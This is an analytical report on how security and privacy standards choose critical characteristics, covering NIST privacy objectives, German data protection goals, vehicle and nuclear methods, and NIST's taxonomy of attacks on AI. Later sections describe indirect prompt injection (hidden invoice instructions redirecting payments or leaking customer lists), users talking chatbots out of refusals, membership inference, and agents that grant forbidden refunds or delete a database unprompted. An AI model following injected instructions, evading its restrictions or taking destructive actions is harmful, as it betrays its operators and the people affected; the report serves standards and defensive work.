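*Disassociability* means that a system can process information "without association to individuals or devices beyond the operational requirements of the system". A utility has to link a household to its monthly total to send a bill, but it may not need to know how much each household used at seven in the evening if it only wants to forecast demand for the whole street. Brooks and colleagues add that a link to a person does not become an operational requirement just because it is difficult to remove. An agency may decide that removing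 the link costs too much, but it then has to treat the remaining link as a risk it has accepted.

The objectives can also connect a privacy promise to evidence that it is kept. NIST's example is an identity broker, a service that passes login details between websites and the companies that vouch for users' identities. If an agency's privacy policy says the broker cannot see users' personal attributes, the technical measures that prevent it from seeing them are evidence that the policy is true.

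### The German list

Germany's data protection authorities were working on the same problem but started from the law. In November 2016 their joint conference, the DSK, adopted a trial version of *The Standard Data Protection Model* (2016), with only Bavaria abstaining. The model is a method for inspecting and advising organisations. The federal commissioner's guide, BfDI's *The standard data protection model*, describes it as a way to translate the requirements of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, into concrete technical and organisational measures. The authorities have since revised the model several times, most recently as version 3.1a according to 2B Advice's *What is the Standard Data Protection Model (SDM)?* (2025).

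According to DataGuidance, a regulatory research service, version 3 has seven goals: the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability, plus data minimisation, transparency, unlinkability and intervenability. Unlinkability means keeping data collected for different purposes separate so that, for example, an insurer cannot combine meter readings with medical claims. Transparency means that people and inspectors can find out what an organisation does with personal data and which systems it uses. Intervenability here concerns people's rights over their data, not the power to halt a running system.

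| What people need | NIST's objective | Nearest German goal | A possible check for smart meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know what happens to their data | predictability | transparency | Can customers correctly say who sees their readings? |
| To have data corrected or deleted | manageability | intervenability | Can staff delete one household's readings from every copy? |
| To avoid unnecessary links to them | disassociability | unlinkability and data minimisation | Can planners forecast demand without knowing which household is which? |

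The matches are not exact. An organisation that can delete records but refuses every customer's request has manageability in NIST's sense, but not intervenability. Still, NIST started from risk management and the German authorities from European law, and they found much the same three things missing from the triad. This is some evidence that the gap is real, but the two findings were not independent, since privacy researchers read each other's work and NIST cites some European research.

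German privacy researchers also arrange six of the goals in pairs that are in tension. Confidentiality is in tension with availability because each extra copy that keeps data accessible can also leak. Integrity is in tension with intervenability because a record is harder to keep fixed and complete if people can have it changed or deleted. Transparency is in tension with unlinkability. If a utility logs every use of a customer's readings so that it can account for them later, the log links that customer to a series of events.

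NIST later reached a similar view. Its draft of *Privacy Framework 1.1* (NIST, 2025) gives the example of an organisation that encrypts or distributes personal data so thoroughly that it cannot read the data itself. This hides the data well, but the organisation may be unable to give people copies of their own data when they ask. NIST advises using a risk assessment to decide which values matter most in each case.

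Conflicts between characteristics complicate the FIPS 200 rule that the highest rating governs, because that rule is based on the idea that the properties tend to fail together. If two conflicting characteristics are both rated "high", an engineer knows that both matter a great deal but not which one to prioritize. A standard that adds a characteristic that conflicts with another also needs to include a way to settle the conflict, or at least make somebody responsible for settling it.

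### Are the new objectives measurable, and does anyone use them?

The main objection to the three privacy objectives is that they are harder to measure than confidentiality, integrity and availability, and that few organisations use them. Brooks and colleagues at NIST largely concede the first point, accepting that more research is needed on how to measure the effectiveness of privacy controls and assess the impact on individuals. That impact is hard to assess because only individuals experience a privacy problem directly, and they experience it differently. An agency may use the harm to itself, such as legal expenses or a loss of trust, as a stand-in, but that harm can be small when the people affected never find out what happened or have no way to complain.

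NIST's definition of likelihood has a similar weakness, because it is the probability that a data action becomes problematic for "a representative or typical individual". Most households might not care whether a utility can tell when they are at home, but someone hiding from a violent former partner would care very much. An agency that surveys typical customers could easily miss that person.

On the other side, the triad is not as measurable as it looks, since FIPS 199's ratings also depend on managers' judgement. Disassociability even has a mathematical measure for some uses. Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics with enough random noise that the result hardly depends on any one person. If *D* and *D′* are two data sets that differ only in one person's data, a procedure *M* satisfies it when, for every set of possible results *S*,

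Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about that person from the result. Including the person's data can make a result at most about 11% more likely when ε = 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1. NIST published guidelines for evaluating such guarantees in 2025 and has proposed a public database of systems that use them. The measure suits statistics about many people but doesn't help with an individual household's bill. More noise also makes the statistics less accurate. NIST warns that an AI model trained on artificial data generated this way may pick up biases introduced by the process. Predictability and manageability have no comparable number, though a tester can count how many customers understood a notice or how many deletion requests the staff completed.

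There is little evidence on use, and most of it supports the objection. FIPS 199 still requires ratings only for the triad. NIST's security catalogue does contain a control called disassociability, for login systems that several organisations share, but CSF Tools' *IA-8(6): Disassociability* lists it as "Not part of any baseline". An agency that starts from a standard set of controls therefore has to choose to add it. However, this is only one control, and an agency can pursue an objective through controls with other names.

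The objectives have done somewhat better in the *Privacy Framework*, a voluntary guide that NIST first published in January 2020. A commentary published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls it one of the most influential documents in their field. The 2025 draft lists the privacy objectives with the security objectives in an appendix on risk management practices. The five functions in the main text have different names (Identify, Govern, Control, Communicate and Protect), but some of the thinking behind the objectives remains in their wording. Control involves managing data "with sufficient granularity", which is close to manageability, and Communicate involves giving people a "reliable understanding" of how an organisation processes data, which is close to predictability. Centraleyes' *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1* (2026), a software vendor's guide, still describes the new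 version as a draft, although NIST had promised the final text for 2026.

The argument about authorised activity has lasted better than the three terms. In the new draft, NIST repeats the smart meter example, notes that the meters were "operating as intended", and adds a section on AI. Some of the risks in that section come from attacks, such as working out whether a model's training data included a particular person. Others arise without an attacker, as when an AI system estimates personal attributes that someone never disclosed. A shop creates this second kind of risk if it uses a model to predict from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, then uses the prediction as planned.

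## How vehicle and nuclear standards find critical characteristics from possible harm

Car makers and nuclear plant operators work out the critical characteristics of each product separately, starting from possible harm. They ask what could go wrong with a particular brake controller or temperature gauge and work back to the qualities it must keep, so two products in the same car or power plant can have different lists. NIST and the German authorities also started from harm, in their case harm to people from the use of personal data, but each produced a fixed list for every organisation to use.

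### From a forged message to a collision

ISO and SAE International's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) covers the electrical and electronic systems in mass-produced vehicles. Companies carry out its threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) from the viewpoint of road users, including passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and vehicle owners. An attack that only embarrasses the car maker therefore has no impact under TARA, whereas a company that follows ISO/IEC 27000 would judge the same attack by its own objectives.

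A modern car contains many small computers that exchange messages over an internal network. ISO/SAE gives the example of an attacker sending false messages to the computer that controls the brakes. The table shows the whole assessment of this attack. The scenario and attack path come from the standard, but the ratings and final decision are illustrative.

| Step | Result for the forged braking message |
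|---|---|
| Damage scenario | The car brakes fully at high speed and the car behind hits it |
| Asset and property | Integrity of the braking function's data communication |
| Threat scenario | An attacker forges messages to the brake computer |
| Impact | Safety severe, finance major, operation major, privacy negligible |
| Attack path | The attacker takes over the car's mobile-network unit, then its gateway computer, which passes on false braking requests |
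| Attack feasibility | Low, because the attack takes a lot of effort |
| Risk value | 3 out of 5 for safety |
| Treatment | Reduce the risk, for example by making the brake computer check who sent each message |

ISO/SAE doesn't require these steps to follow a strict order. But an asset belongs in the assessment only if losing one of its properties would lead to damage, so engineers have to consider the damage, such as a collision, before they can justify protecting a message.

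Companies rate the impact on safety, finance, operation and privacy separately, each as severe, major, moderate or negligible. They derive the safety rating from ISO 26262, the standard for preventing dangerous malfunctions in cars, and can reuse their safety engineers' existing work. ISO/SAE does not weight the four kinds of harm against each other. If a company rates a collision as severe for safety, it may skip the financial rating, as long as it can argue that the financial harm matters less.

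The feasibility of an attack depends on how much effort it takes. One way to estimate it is to consider how much time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment an attacker would need, and how long the opportunity lasts. If several attack paths lead to the same result, the company can use the feasibility of the easiest one.

For the risk value, companies choose their own table or formula, provided that the result lies between 1, for minimal risk, and 5. One formula that fits is

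risk = 1 + *I* × *F*

where *I* is 0, 1, 1.5 or 2 as impact goes from negligible to severe, and *F* is 0, 1, 1.5 or 2 as feasibility goes from very low to high. The forged message has a severe impact and a low feasibility, so its risk is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. If someone then publishes a tool that makes the attack easy, *F* rises to 2 and the risk to 5, although neither the car nor the possible collision has changed. The formula also has an awkward feature. When feasibility is very low, the risk is 1 however many people the attack could kill, so a company that uses it needs to be very sure of its estimate of the effort.

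### Properties and harms on separate lists

ISO/SAE defines a cybersecurity property as an "attribute that can be worth protecting", and notes that such attributes "include confidentiality, integrity and/or availability". These three remain the working list, though the wording leaves room for others. Safety is instead one of the scales on which a company rates the damage when a property fails.

FIPS 199 gives each property a single rating that covers every kind of harm. With four ratings, a car maker can see whether a loss of integrity would injure someone or just cost them money. It also doesn't need a new security property for each kind of harm. ISO/SAE allows further impact categories. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), a review of such methods, says this requires "a suitable justification". The standard itself is less strict and only notes that a company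 can share its reasons with its suppliers and customers.

This approach requires a broad reading of confidentiality, integrity and availability. ISO/SAE describes the forged messages as a loss of integrity of the messages and "thereby" of the braking function. ISO/IEC defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", but a brake is not accurate or complete in the way a file is. ITU would have treated a forged message as a failure to authenticate its origin. ISO/SAE's vocabulary has forty terms but does not define integrity, which makes this broad reading easy.

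Authenticity can still enter the analysis through the search for threats. ISO/SAE suggests that analysts use existing threat lists, such as STRIDE. Its six headings include spoofing (posing as someone else) and repudiation, so an engineer who uses STRIDE will consider forged senders even if nobody has added authenticity to the properties.

The method depends on people anticipating the relevant damage. If nobody imagines that a car could brake by itself, nobody looks for the message that would cause it. Ruddle, Devaraj and Martin (2023), in *Improving the identification of damage and threat scenarios in ISO/SAE 21434*, address how companies find such scenarios and how consistently they define them. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, argue that existing frameworks fall short for self-driving cars, where software makes decisions that a driver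 used to make, because the frameworks' designers had conventional vehicles in mind.

### How a nuclear plant accepts an ordinary part

By the 1990s, many suppliers had given up the quality assurance programmes that US nuclear rules require, and plants wanted to replace ageing instruments with ordinary commercial ones. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members include electricity companies, described how to do this in its *Guideline on Evaluation and Acceptance of Commercial Grade Digital Equipment* (1996). Before a plant relies on a commercial part for safety, the plant or another organisation must obtain reasonable assurance that the part will do its job, equivalent to the assurance for a part made under a nuclear quality assurance programme. Regulators call this process dedication.

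Nuclear engineers defined the term "critical characteristics" long before anyone applied it to AI. Part 21 of the US nuclear regulations, as given in eCFR's *§ 21.3 Definitions*, describes them as the "important design, material, and performance characteristics" of a commercial item. Verifying them must give "reasonable assurance that the item will perform its intended safety function". The regulator last amended the section in March 2026, but EPRI quoted the same definition thirty years ago.

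This definition sets a purpose instead of listing characteristics, so the buyer has to work out which ones serve it. EPRI draws two conditions from this. The device must need each critical characteristic for its safety function, so features that are merely useful don't count. Together, the characteristics must be enough to give reasonable assurance. A list like the 26 security properties in Falade's review would probably fail the first condition for almost any device, and a list of three could easily fail the second.

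The definition also makes verification essential. For power plants, eCFR excludes an item from the commercial route if its defects can be found only by inspections during design and manufacture, because the buyer could not then verify all of its critical characteristics.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants, set out the order of work in slides that Energiforsk, a Swedish energy research organisation, has put online:

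1. Determine the item's safety function and the conditions in which it will work.
2. Classify the item according to its function.
3. Review the supplier's technical data.
4. Select the critical characteristics.
5. Decide what result would be acceptable for each.
6. Verify them through tests and inspections, a survey of the supplier, checks during manufacture, or the past record of the item or supplier.

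For digital equipment, EPRI adds a failure analysis that runs alongside these steps and can change the list. Engineers ask how the whole system could fail, what the consequences would be and which faults in the device could cause the failure. For example, if they plan for an operator to take over when a controller fails, the operator has to know about the failure, so an immediate alarm may become a requirement. If the controller can raise an alarm only through an optional extra, that extra may become a critical characteristic too, though a buyer who started from the supplier's brochure would probably have missed it.

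### Why testing the finished device was not enough

Buyers of mechanical and electrical parts mostly needed to verify physical characteristics, such as size and mounting, and performance characteristics, such as how long a circuit breaker takes to open. EPRI added a third category, dependability, for equipment that contains computers. Dependability includes reliability, the quality built into the design, how the device handles its own failures, and how the supplier controls changes and reports problems.

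EPRI's main reason is that software doesn't wear out. Hardware usually fails because of a manufacturing defect or ageing, and inspections can often catch both. Software fails because its design contained an error from the start or doesn't suit the job. A device can pass every test in the buyer's workshop and still contain an error that appears only under an untested combination of conditions.

Duplicate equipment may not protect against software errors. If two independent controllers each fail to respond once in a thousand emergencies, they should fail together about once in a million. But if they run the same software, one error can disable both in the same emergency. EPRI calls this a common cause failure and describes it as the most notable concern about digital technology in safety systems.

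The buyer therefore also needs evidence about how the supplier made the device. EPRI illustrates how much with four invented cases.

| Device | What a failure could lead to | How the buyer gets assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Meter that shows one value | Operators read a wrong value, though other instruments can help them | Tests and operating history, with no survey of the supplier |
| Similar meter that also starts a pump | Radioactive water spills | The same, plus a survey of the supplier |
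| Controller that cools a room of safety equipment | The room gets too hot | A longer survey, extra tests and a symbol that flashes while the program runs |
| Controllers that start emergency functions | Emergency cooling doesn't start automatically | A detailed design review, and a check that operators can start it by hand |

Both meters come from the same supplier and product line, but the one that starts the pump has additional critical characteristics, such as the water level at which the pump starts and the supplier's control over changes to the device. EPRI gives both the greater complexity and the possible spill as reasons for the extra work, so the evidence a plant needs does not depend on consequences alone. Vehicle engineers are developing a similar approach. DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, lists a draft on cybersecurity assurance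 levels, which companies can use to decide how thoroughly to test a product.

In the emergency system example, the plant first considers a controller that it already uses elsewhere. The supplier makes it hard to review the design, won't promise to tell the plant about software changes, and installs its latest software whenever it repairs a unit. The plant rejects the controller. Testing the finished device could not have solved this problem, because the supplier might change the software afterward.

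Buyers had looked into such matters before 1996, through surveys of the supplier and its quality assurance programme. EPRI made them critical characteristics so that buyers would address and document them properly. This weakens the argument that a standard can always require a control without naming a characteristic for it, because EPRI thought that naming the characteristic would change what buyers did. However, EPRI says that its three categories are only for convenience and that their names have no formal significance. Each entry still needs an acceptance criterion and a method of verification.

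Some of EPRI's entries would not belong in a list of security properties. Problem reporting, for example, is something a supplier does, not a quality of a meter. Mixing the two is workable when one plant is accepting one device, but it would be harder to manage in a standard that many companies use to define incidents and rate impacts.

A draft of NRC's *RG 1.250* (2022) confirms that NRC staff found EPRI's method acceptable. But the method is demanding, and suppliers can decline to sell to plants. In a 1995 notice, NRC reported a petitioner's complaint that the rules on commercial parts were unworkable and had even led vendors to refuse to supply plants. Certification could reduce the burden, because a supplier could show the same certificate to many buyers. In 2022 an NRC advisory subcommittee discussed industry guidance on using certificates under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related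 electronics, to support accepting digital equipment.

### What carries over to AI

The comparison that follows is an inference from the methods in these ISO/SAE and EPRI documents, which are not about general-purpose AI models. Neither body has proposed the comparison.

Separating properties from harms also works well for AI. Suppose a committee worries that a chatbot might give dangerous medical advice. It could add "safety" to the security properties, or it could rate the safety damage as severe and then ask which property of the chatbot had failed. If no existing property fits, the committee has found a gap and knows which harm the new characteristic must prevent. This works only if the committee defines its properties more tightly than ISO/SAE does. Otherwise, "loss of integrity of the chatbot's function" could describe almost any bad answer, and the committee would never find a gap.

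EPRI's insistence on a way to verify each characteristic is also useful. Suppose a hospital buys a model to flag scans for a radiologist to check for tumours. A failure analysis might show that the supplier could replace the model overnight with a version that misses more tumours on images from older scanners. The hospital's acceptance tests would no longer apply, and it might be months before anyone noticed. It is therefore a critical characteristic that the version in use is the one the hospital tested. The hospital could verify this by having the contract require notice of model changes and by comparing the model's identifier with its records each morning.

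The assumption of a fixed function is much harder to carry over to AI. A meter has one intended safety function, which the buyer knows. A general-purpose model may draft letters for one customer and check drug doses for another, so its developer cannot derive one set of critical characteristics that suits both. EPRI warns that accepting a device for one application doesn't by itself qualify it for others, although one survey can cover several uses that the plant already expects.

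Vehicle engineers have a milder version of this problem. ISO/SAE calls a component "out-of-context" when its maker develops it without a particular vehicle system in mind, such as a processing unit for several systems. The maker assumes some security requirements and designs the component to meet them. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, reports that the working group he helps to lead plans more guidance on such components and a new "generic component" concept. He expected work on the second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years.

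An AI developer could likewise publish the uses and requirements it had assumed, and leave each customer to check them against its own system. That would help a hospital that wants a model for one task, but it would help much less with a public chatbot. Users can ask a chatbot to do things the developer never considered, whereas passengers cannot change what a car's processing unit is used for.

Attackers also limit what buyers can learn from a good record. EPRI's cooling controller has about 1,500 units in service and no reported software deficiencies, which is reassuring if future conditions resemble past ones. The same assumption lies behind a common rule of thumb for testing. If a system passes *n* tests that resemble real use, chosen at random, with no failures, then with 95% confidence

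failure rate < 3/*n* (approximately)

so 3,000 clean tests suggest fewer than one failure in a thousand uses. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Someone who tries thousands of wordings until one works can then use it every time, and a failure rate measured on ordinary requests gives no warning of this.

ISO/SAE does assume an intelligent attacker, so its method suits AI better in this respect. Its weakness is the feasibility rating, which can quickly become outdated because a new way to trick a model may take weeks to invent but can then be reused by anyone who copies a paragraph. ISO/SAE requires car makers to keep monitoring security information and to set criteria for deciding which of it matters to their products. An AI standard that used the same risk value would also need to include this requirement, and to specify what kind of news should make a company rate an attack again.

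## How NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI came to include misuse

Car makers and nuclear plant operators can work back from possible harm because they know what a brake or a gauge is for. For AI, NIST instead collected the attacks that researchers had described and sorted them by what they damage. It has revised this taxonomy several times since 2019 and has departed from the triad twice. It first replaced confidentiality with privacy, then added misuse for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Misuse means using a working system to cause harm that its developer tried to prevent.

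### From consequences to objectives

NIST published the first version as a draft, NISTIR 8269, titled *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data, and of defences against them. Tabassi and colleagues divided the subject into attacks, defences and consequences. They classified the consequences as violations of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and treated a violation of privacy, such as obtaining someone's medical records, as a kind of confidentiality violation.

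Earlier surveys treated consequences as part of the attacker's intent. Tabassi and colleagues separated consequences from intent because defences also affect the outcome, and because attackers may cause something they didn't intend. For example, someone might tamper with a hospital's training scans so that its model will miss one patient's tumour, but do it so clumsily that the model becomes useless for everybody. The attacker meant to violate integrity but violated availability.

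NIST gave up this separation in AI 100-2, the draft that replaced NISTIR 8269. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), sorted attacks by the attacker's objective: availability breakdown, integrity violation or privacy compromise. This suits designers, who have to imagine what attackers might want, better than incident teams, who see the damage first and may never learn what the attacker was after.

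### The main attacks

NIST's latest finalised edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), distinguishes generative AI from predictive AI, such as a model that labels scans. The table shows where the taxonomy places the main attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Makes small changes to an input so that a finished model misreads it, for example taking a stop sign for a speed limit sign | integrity |
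| Poisoning | Tampers with the training data or the model itself | integrity if the aim is particular wrong results, availability if it is to ruin the model for everyone |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that make the model use far more time or energy than usual | availability |
| Membership inference | Works out from a model's answers whether its training data included a particular record | privacy |
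| Model extraction | Queries a model to learn its design or weights, or to build a close copy | privacy |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in a document or web page that a generative model will read later | availability, integrity or privacy |

Indirect prompt injection works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel and can treat data as instructions. Suppose a retailer's AI system reads invoices and schedules payments. A fraudster could violate integrity by hiding an instruction in an invoice to pay a different account. An instruction to email the customer list to a stranger would violate privacy, and one that kept the system too busy to process other invoices would violate availability. Because the same attack can violate any of these properties, the retailer can't tell from the attack alone which one is at risk.

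The 2025 edition's index gives each attack an identifier and lists some attacks under several objectives. Alongside the objectives, it has a heading for supply chain attacks, which describes how an attacker gets in rather than what the victim loses. An auditor who treated every heading as a property to test would therefore wrongly include supply chain attacks.

Vassilev and colleagues also use "objective" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, defining objectives "in terms of the system properties they seek to violate". They note that model extraction, for example, is often a step towards other attacks. Someone who has copied the hospital's model can practise on the copy until they find changes to a scan that also fool the original. The taxonomy classifies the copying under privacy, even if the attacker's aim is to make the hospital miss tumours. Defining objectives by system property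 makes the list more useful to a standards committee than a list of motives would be.

NIST's taxonomy excludes attacks on the computers that run AI, which it leaves to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. It therefore doesn't cover breaking into a server to download a model's weights, but it does cover reconstructing a similar model from the original's answers to questions.

### Privacy in place of confidentiality

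NIST's taxonomy treated privacy as part of confidentiality in 2019, but by 2025 it treated the confidentiality of a model as part of privacy. Oprea and Vassilev replaced confidentiality with privacy in 2023, in a sentence that referred to the three main security violations, including confidentiality, and then listed "privacy compromise" as the matching objective. They did not explain the change.

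Vassilev and colleagues gave a reason two years later. They acknowledged that "confidentiality" is the more common term in traditional cybersecurity, but said that researchers who study attacks on AI have tended to use "privacy" to cover both the extraction of information about a model, such as its weights, and a model's output revealing what people expected to stay private, such as its training data.

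This is mostly an argument from usage, but there is a technical point behind it. An organisation can keep its training data secret throughout training and still end up with a model that reveals some of it. Membership inference shows how. A model's "loss" on an example measures how badly its prediction fits the correct answer, and training reduces the loss on the examples in the training data. In one simple and widely used method, the attacker guesses that a record *x* was in the training data if

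loss(*x*) < average loss on the training examples

An insurer that already has someone's scan could use this to infer that the person took part in a hospital's cancer study, without anyone opening the hospital's files.

ISO's definition of confidentiality covers this case, because information has reached an unauthorised person. The best argument for the new word is that "confidentiality" may lead people to check only who can open the files.

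The arguments against it seem stronger for a standard. Model weights are not personal information, so "privacy" is an odd name for what a developer loses when someone copies them. NIST also uses "privacy" elsewhere for harm from planned and permitted processing, as with smart meters, which this taxonomy doesn't cover. The two halves of the category also need different protection. According to Vassilev and colleagues, differential privacy limits membership inference but gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data, not the model. A developer that sees "privacy: high" in a specification could spend its whole budget on the wrong half. CEN/CLC's draft avoids some of this confusion by classing model theft as a confidentiality attack.

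### From abuse to misuse

The fourth objective first appeared in January 2024 under the name "abuse". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), the final version of the 2023 draft, gave generative AI its own taxonomy. Robust Intelligence, a company whose staff helped write that edition, described abuse violations as a new objective unique to generative AI.

Readers did not agree on what "abuse" meant. SC Media, a security news site, explained it as users harming other people by using AI tools to produce malicious content, such as phishing emails or malware. PYMNTS's *NIST Says Defending AI Systems From Cyberattacks 'Hasn't Been Solved'* instead describes an outsider planting false information in a web page or document that an AI system then absorbs, to turn the system away from its intended use. The victim in that case may be the user. PYMNTS's version fits the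 2024 edition better, because that edition had a section on abuse under indirect prompt injection.

The 2025 edition uses only SC Media's meaning and changes the name to "misuse enablement". Vassilev and colleagues define it as an attempt to "deliberately circumvent technical restrictions imposed by the GenAI system's owner" on the system's use, such as a restriction that prevents output that could harm others. The section on indirect prompt injection no longer has a heading for abuse or misuse, and the index lists misuse only with attacks in which the attacker is the system's main user.

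Vassilev and colleagues don't specify which uses are harmful. They argue they don't need to, because ways of getting around safeguards are often similar whatever the safeguards are meant to prevent. This approach is attractive for an international standard because two countries that disagree about which political content a chatbot should refuse to write could still agree on how to test whether users can get around its refusals.

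But the definition depends on what the owner has chosen to restrict. If a scammer gets a convincing phishing email from a model with no restrictions, NIST's definition doesn't count that as an attack, because there was nothing to circumvent, even though the victim is harmed just as much. A standard that counted only circumvented restrictions could make the least careful developer look the most secure, so it would also need a rule about which uses a developer has to restrict.

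NIST uses the word "misuse" differently in its work on incidents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for what most other bodies call AI.) The announcement lists cybersecurity attacks on these systems separately from harms caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The two uses are compatible if the attack is circumventing a safeguard and the misuse is what the attacker does next. A standard would have to specify which of them a company must report, because the developer may be able to detect the attack but may never hear about the misuse.

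### Is a bypassed safeguard an integrity failure?

Vassilev and colleagues consider misuse important because, as models became more capable, developers added technical protections against harmful uses, and attackers began to target those protections. They say less about why the other three objectives could not cover misuse, so this report has to reconstruct that part of their reasoning.

Suppose a developer trained a chatbot to refuse to help with fraud, but someone gets it to help plan one anyway. The service keeps running for everyone else, so availability is unaffected. The answer may contain nothing secret, because the chatbot could have learned all of it from public websites. It may also be accurate, and it is what the user asked for. A typical integrity attack deceives someone who relies on the output, but here the attacker is the one relying on it. The fraud's victim may never have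 used the chatbot.

The counter-view is that misuse is a plain failure of integrity, because the chatbot was supposed to refuse and didn't. NIST's own wording supports this. The 2025 edition defines an integrity violation as one that forces a system "to misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce output that suits the attacker's objective. A developer that trains a chatbot to refuse certain requests intends it to refuse them. The edition also lists "misaligned outputs" under integrity. Read literally, the definition makes misuse a kind of integrity violation and the fourth objective redundant.

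The counter-view holds under that definition but not under the older ones. ISO/IEC defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, and the chatbot's answer could have both. The U.S. Code's definition concerns improper modification or destruction of information, and nobody in this example did either. A federal agency might still be able to log the event, because the statute also counts violating an acceptable use policy as an incident. U.S. law can therefore deal with some misuse without a fourth property, at least when such a policy binds the user.

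A separate category for misuse is useful even to people who accept the broad definition. Suppose a free chatbot has low ratings for confidentiality and availability. If its users expect mistakes and check its answers, an agency might reasonably rate its integrity low too. But if the chatbot could give serious help to a criminal, a separate misuse rating would be high, and so would the chatbot's overall level under FIPS 200.

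The agency could get the same result by raising the integrity rating, but it might then apply the usual integrity controls, such as checking that nobody has altered the files. Those controls wouldn't stop a user from talking an unaltered chatbot out of a refusal.

This supports giving misuse its own place, but misuse isn't a security characteristic, because a security characteristic is a quality worth preserving. The relevant quality is something like a system's ability to keep to the restrictions on its use when someone tries to get around them. NIST's taxonomy has no name for this quality, because Vassilev and colleagues were classifying attacks and didn't need one. A committee that wants developers to specify and test it will have to name it and decide how many failures it would accept in a given number of attempts.

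### The 2026 draft turns to agents

NIST published a draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft has a new number, SP 2400-102e2026, and all five of its authors worked on the 2025 edition. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on AI agents, which take actions through tools to pursue a goal, and includes a new index of those attacks. The 2025 edition had less than a page specifically on agents.

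The announcement confirms that the draft still classifies attacks by the attacker's goals and objectives, but doesn't list the objectives. The draft's keywords include "abuse" and "privacy breach", but these don't show whether the four objectives have changed, because the 2025 edition had the same keywords even though it had renamed the abuse objective.

Agents make it harder to distinguish integrity violations from misuse. Suppose a customer persuades a shop's AI agent to issue a refund that the shop had set it up to refuse. This looks like misuse because the customer got around a restriction. It also looks like an integrity violation because the agent failed to do what the shop intended, to the customer's benefit, and the victim is the shop rather than a stranger. With a chatbot, the two can often be told apart by who was harmed, but that doesn't work here.

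The 2025 index has a similar problem with the attack "compromising connected resources", which it lists under privacy. That fits when an agent leaks the contents of a mailbox. But if an attacker tricks the agent into deleting the mailbox, the attack damages availability, and if the agent sends false messages from the mailbox, it damages integrity. The objectives can cover all three cases only if the index lists the attack under more than one of them.

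### What the selection method finds and misses

In 2019 Tabassi and colleagues searched by keyword for survey papers, reviewed more than a dozen and looked for the most common themes and terms. Where definitions differed, they preferred those that were recent, general and widely used. The later editions drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and their authors' own research. Before NIST released the 2023 draft to the public, the National Security Agency, the FBI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and Google had commented on an earlier version.

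One advantage of this method is that researchers have demonstrated many of the attacks on the list. The method is also fast. NIST's March 2023 draft had no fourth objective, but the final version, published ten months later, had one. By comparison, ISO/IEC took eight years to replace one edition of its overview standard with the next. NIST could move quickly partly because its guidance is voluntary and no national bodies had to vote on it.

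The taxonomy's main disadvantage is that the attacks researchers study most are not necessarily the ones that do most harm. Tabassi and colleagues found that most research had dealt with one type of machine learning, usually for sorting images. By July 2024, a search found more than 11,354 papers on the subject since 2021, so Vassilev and colleagues had to limit themselves to the "most widely studied and currently effective" attacks. They don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on how people use a system. A hospital can learn from the taxonomy that evasion and model extraction exist, but not which of them would hurt its patients. The taxonomy would work better as a list of threats within a method like ISO/SAE's, where engineers have already worked out the possible damage, than as a way to choose critical characteristics.

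The taxonomy also leaves out failures that have no attacker. Tabassi and colleagues excluded unintentional causes such as design flaws and biased data, and the later editions largely do the same. If a supplier replaces the hospital's model with a worse one, none of the objectives applies, although a patient whose tumour is missed is harmed just as much as if an evasion attack had caused the error.

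That limit is sensible for a taxonomy of attacks, but it becomes a problem if people treat the taxonomy as a complete account of what can go wrong. NIST intends the taxonomy to inform other standards, and in a presentation on the 2025 edition, Vassilev says the index was added partly to help industry build compliance-checking products. A product built only from that index would not check for the fault in the replacement model.

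Outside the taxonomy, NIST has also considered harm that involves no attacker. In January 2026 it asked the public for information on securing AI agents, in a Federal Register notice (2026) that lists the taxonomy among its resources. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the request also covered uncompromised models that could still undermine "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". This might happen if a model follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) went further and defined a type of incident in which no adversary directs the agent. For example, an agent that deletes a customer database while tidying up files makes the data unavailable even if nobody tricked it into doing so.

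## How European AI security standards build on threats and provisions

NIST classifies attacks on AI but leaves companies to decide how much to do about them. European bodies have had to be more prescriptive, because the EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to resist attack and their makers need to know what protection is enough. These bodies have mostly kept the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability unchanged and based their requirements either on a list of threats or on a list of actions to take at each stage of a system's life.

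### ENISA's two readings of AI cybersecurity

Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) wrote *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, while the AI Act was still a draft. The paper surveys standards that might support the Act. In their narrow reading, the cybersecurity of AI means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI components, and of related data and processes, throughout a system's life. Their broad reading adds what they call trustworthiness features: data quality, oversight, robustness, accuracy, explainability, transparency and traceability.

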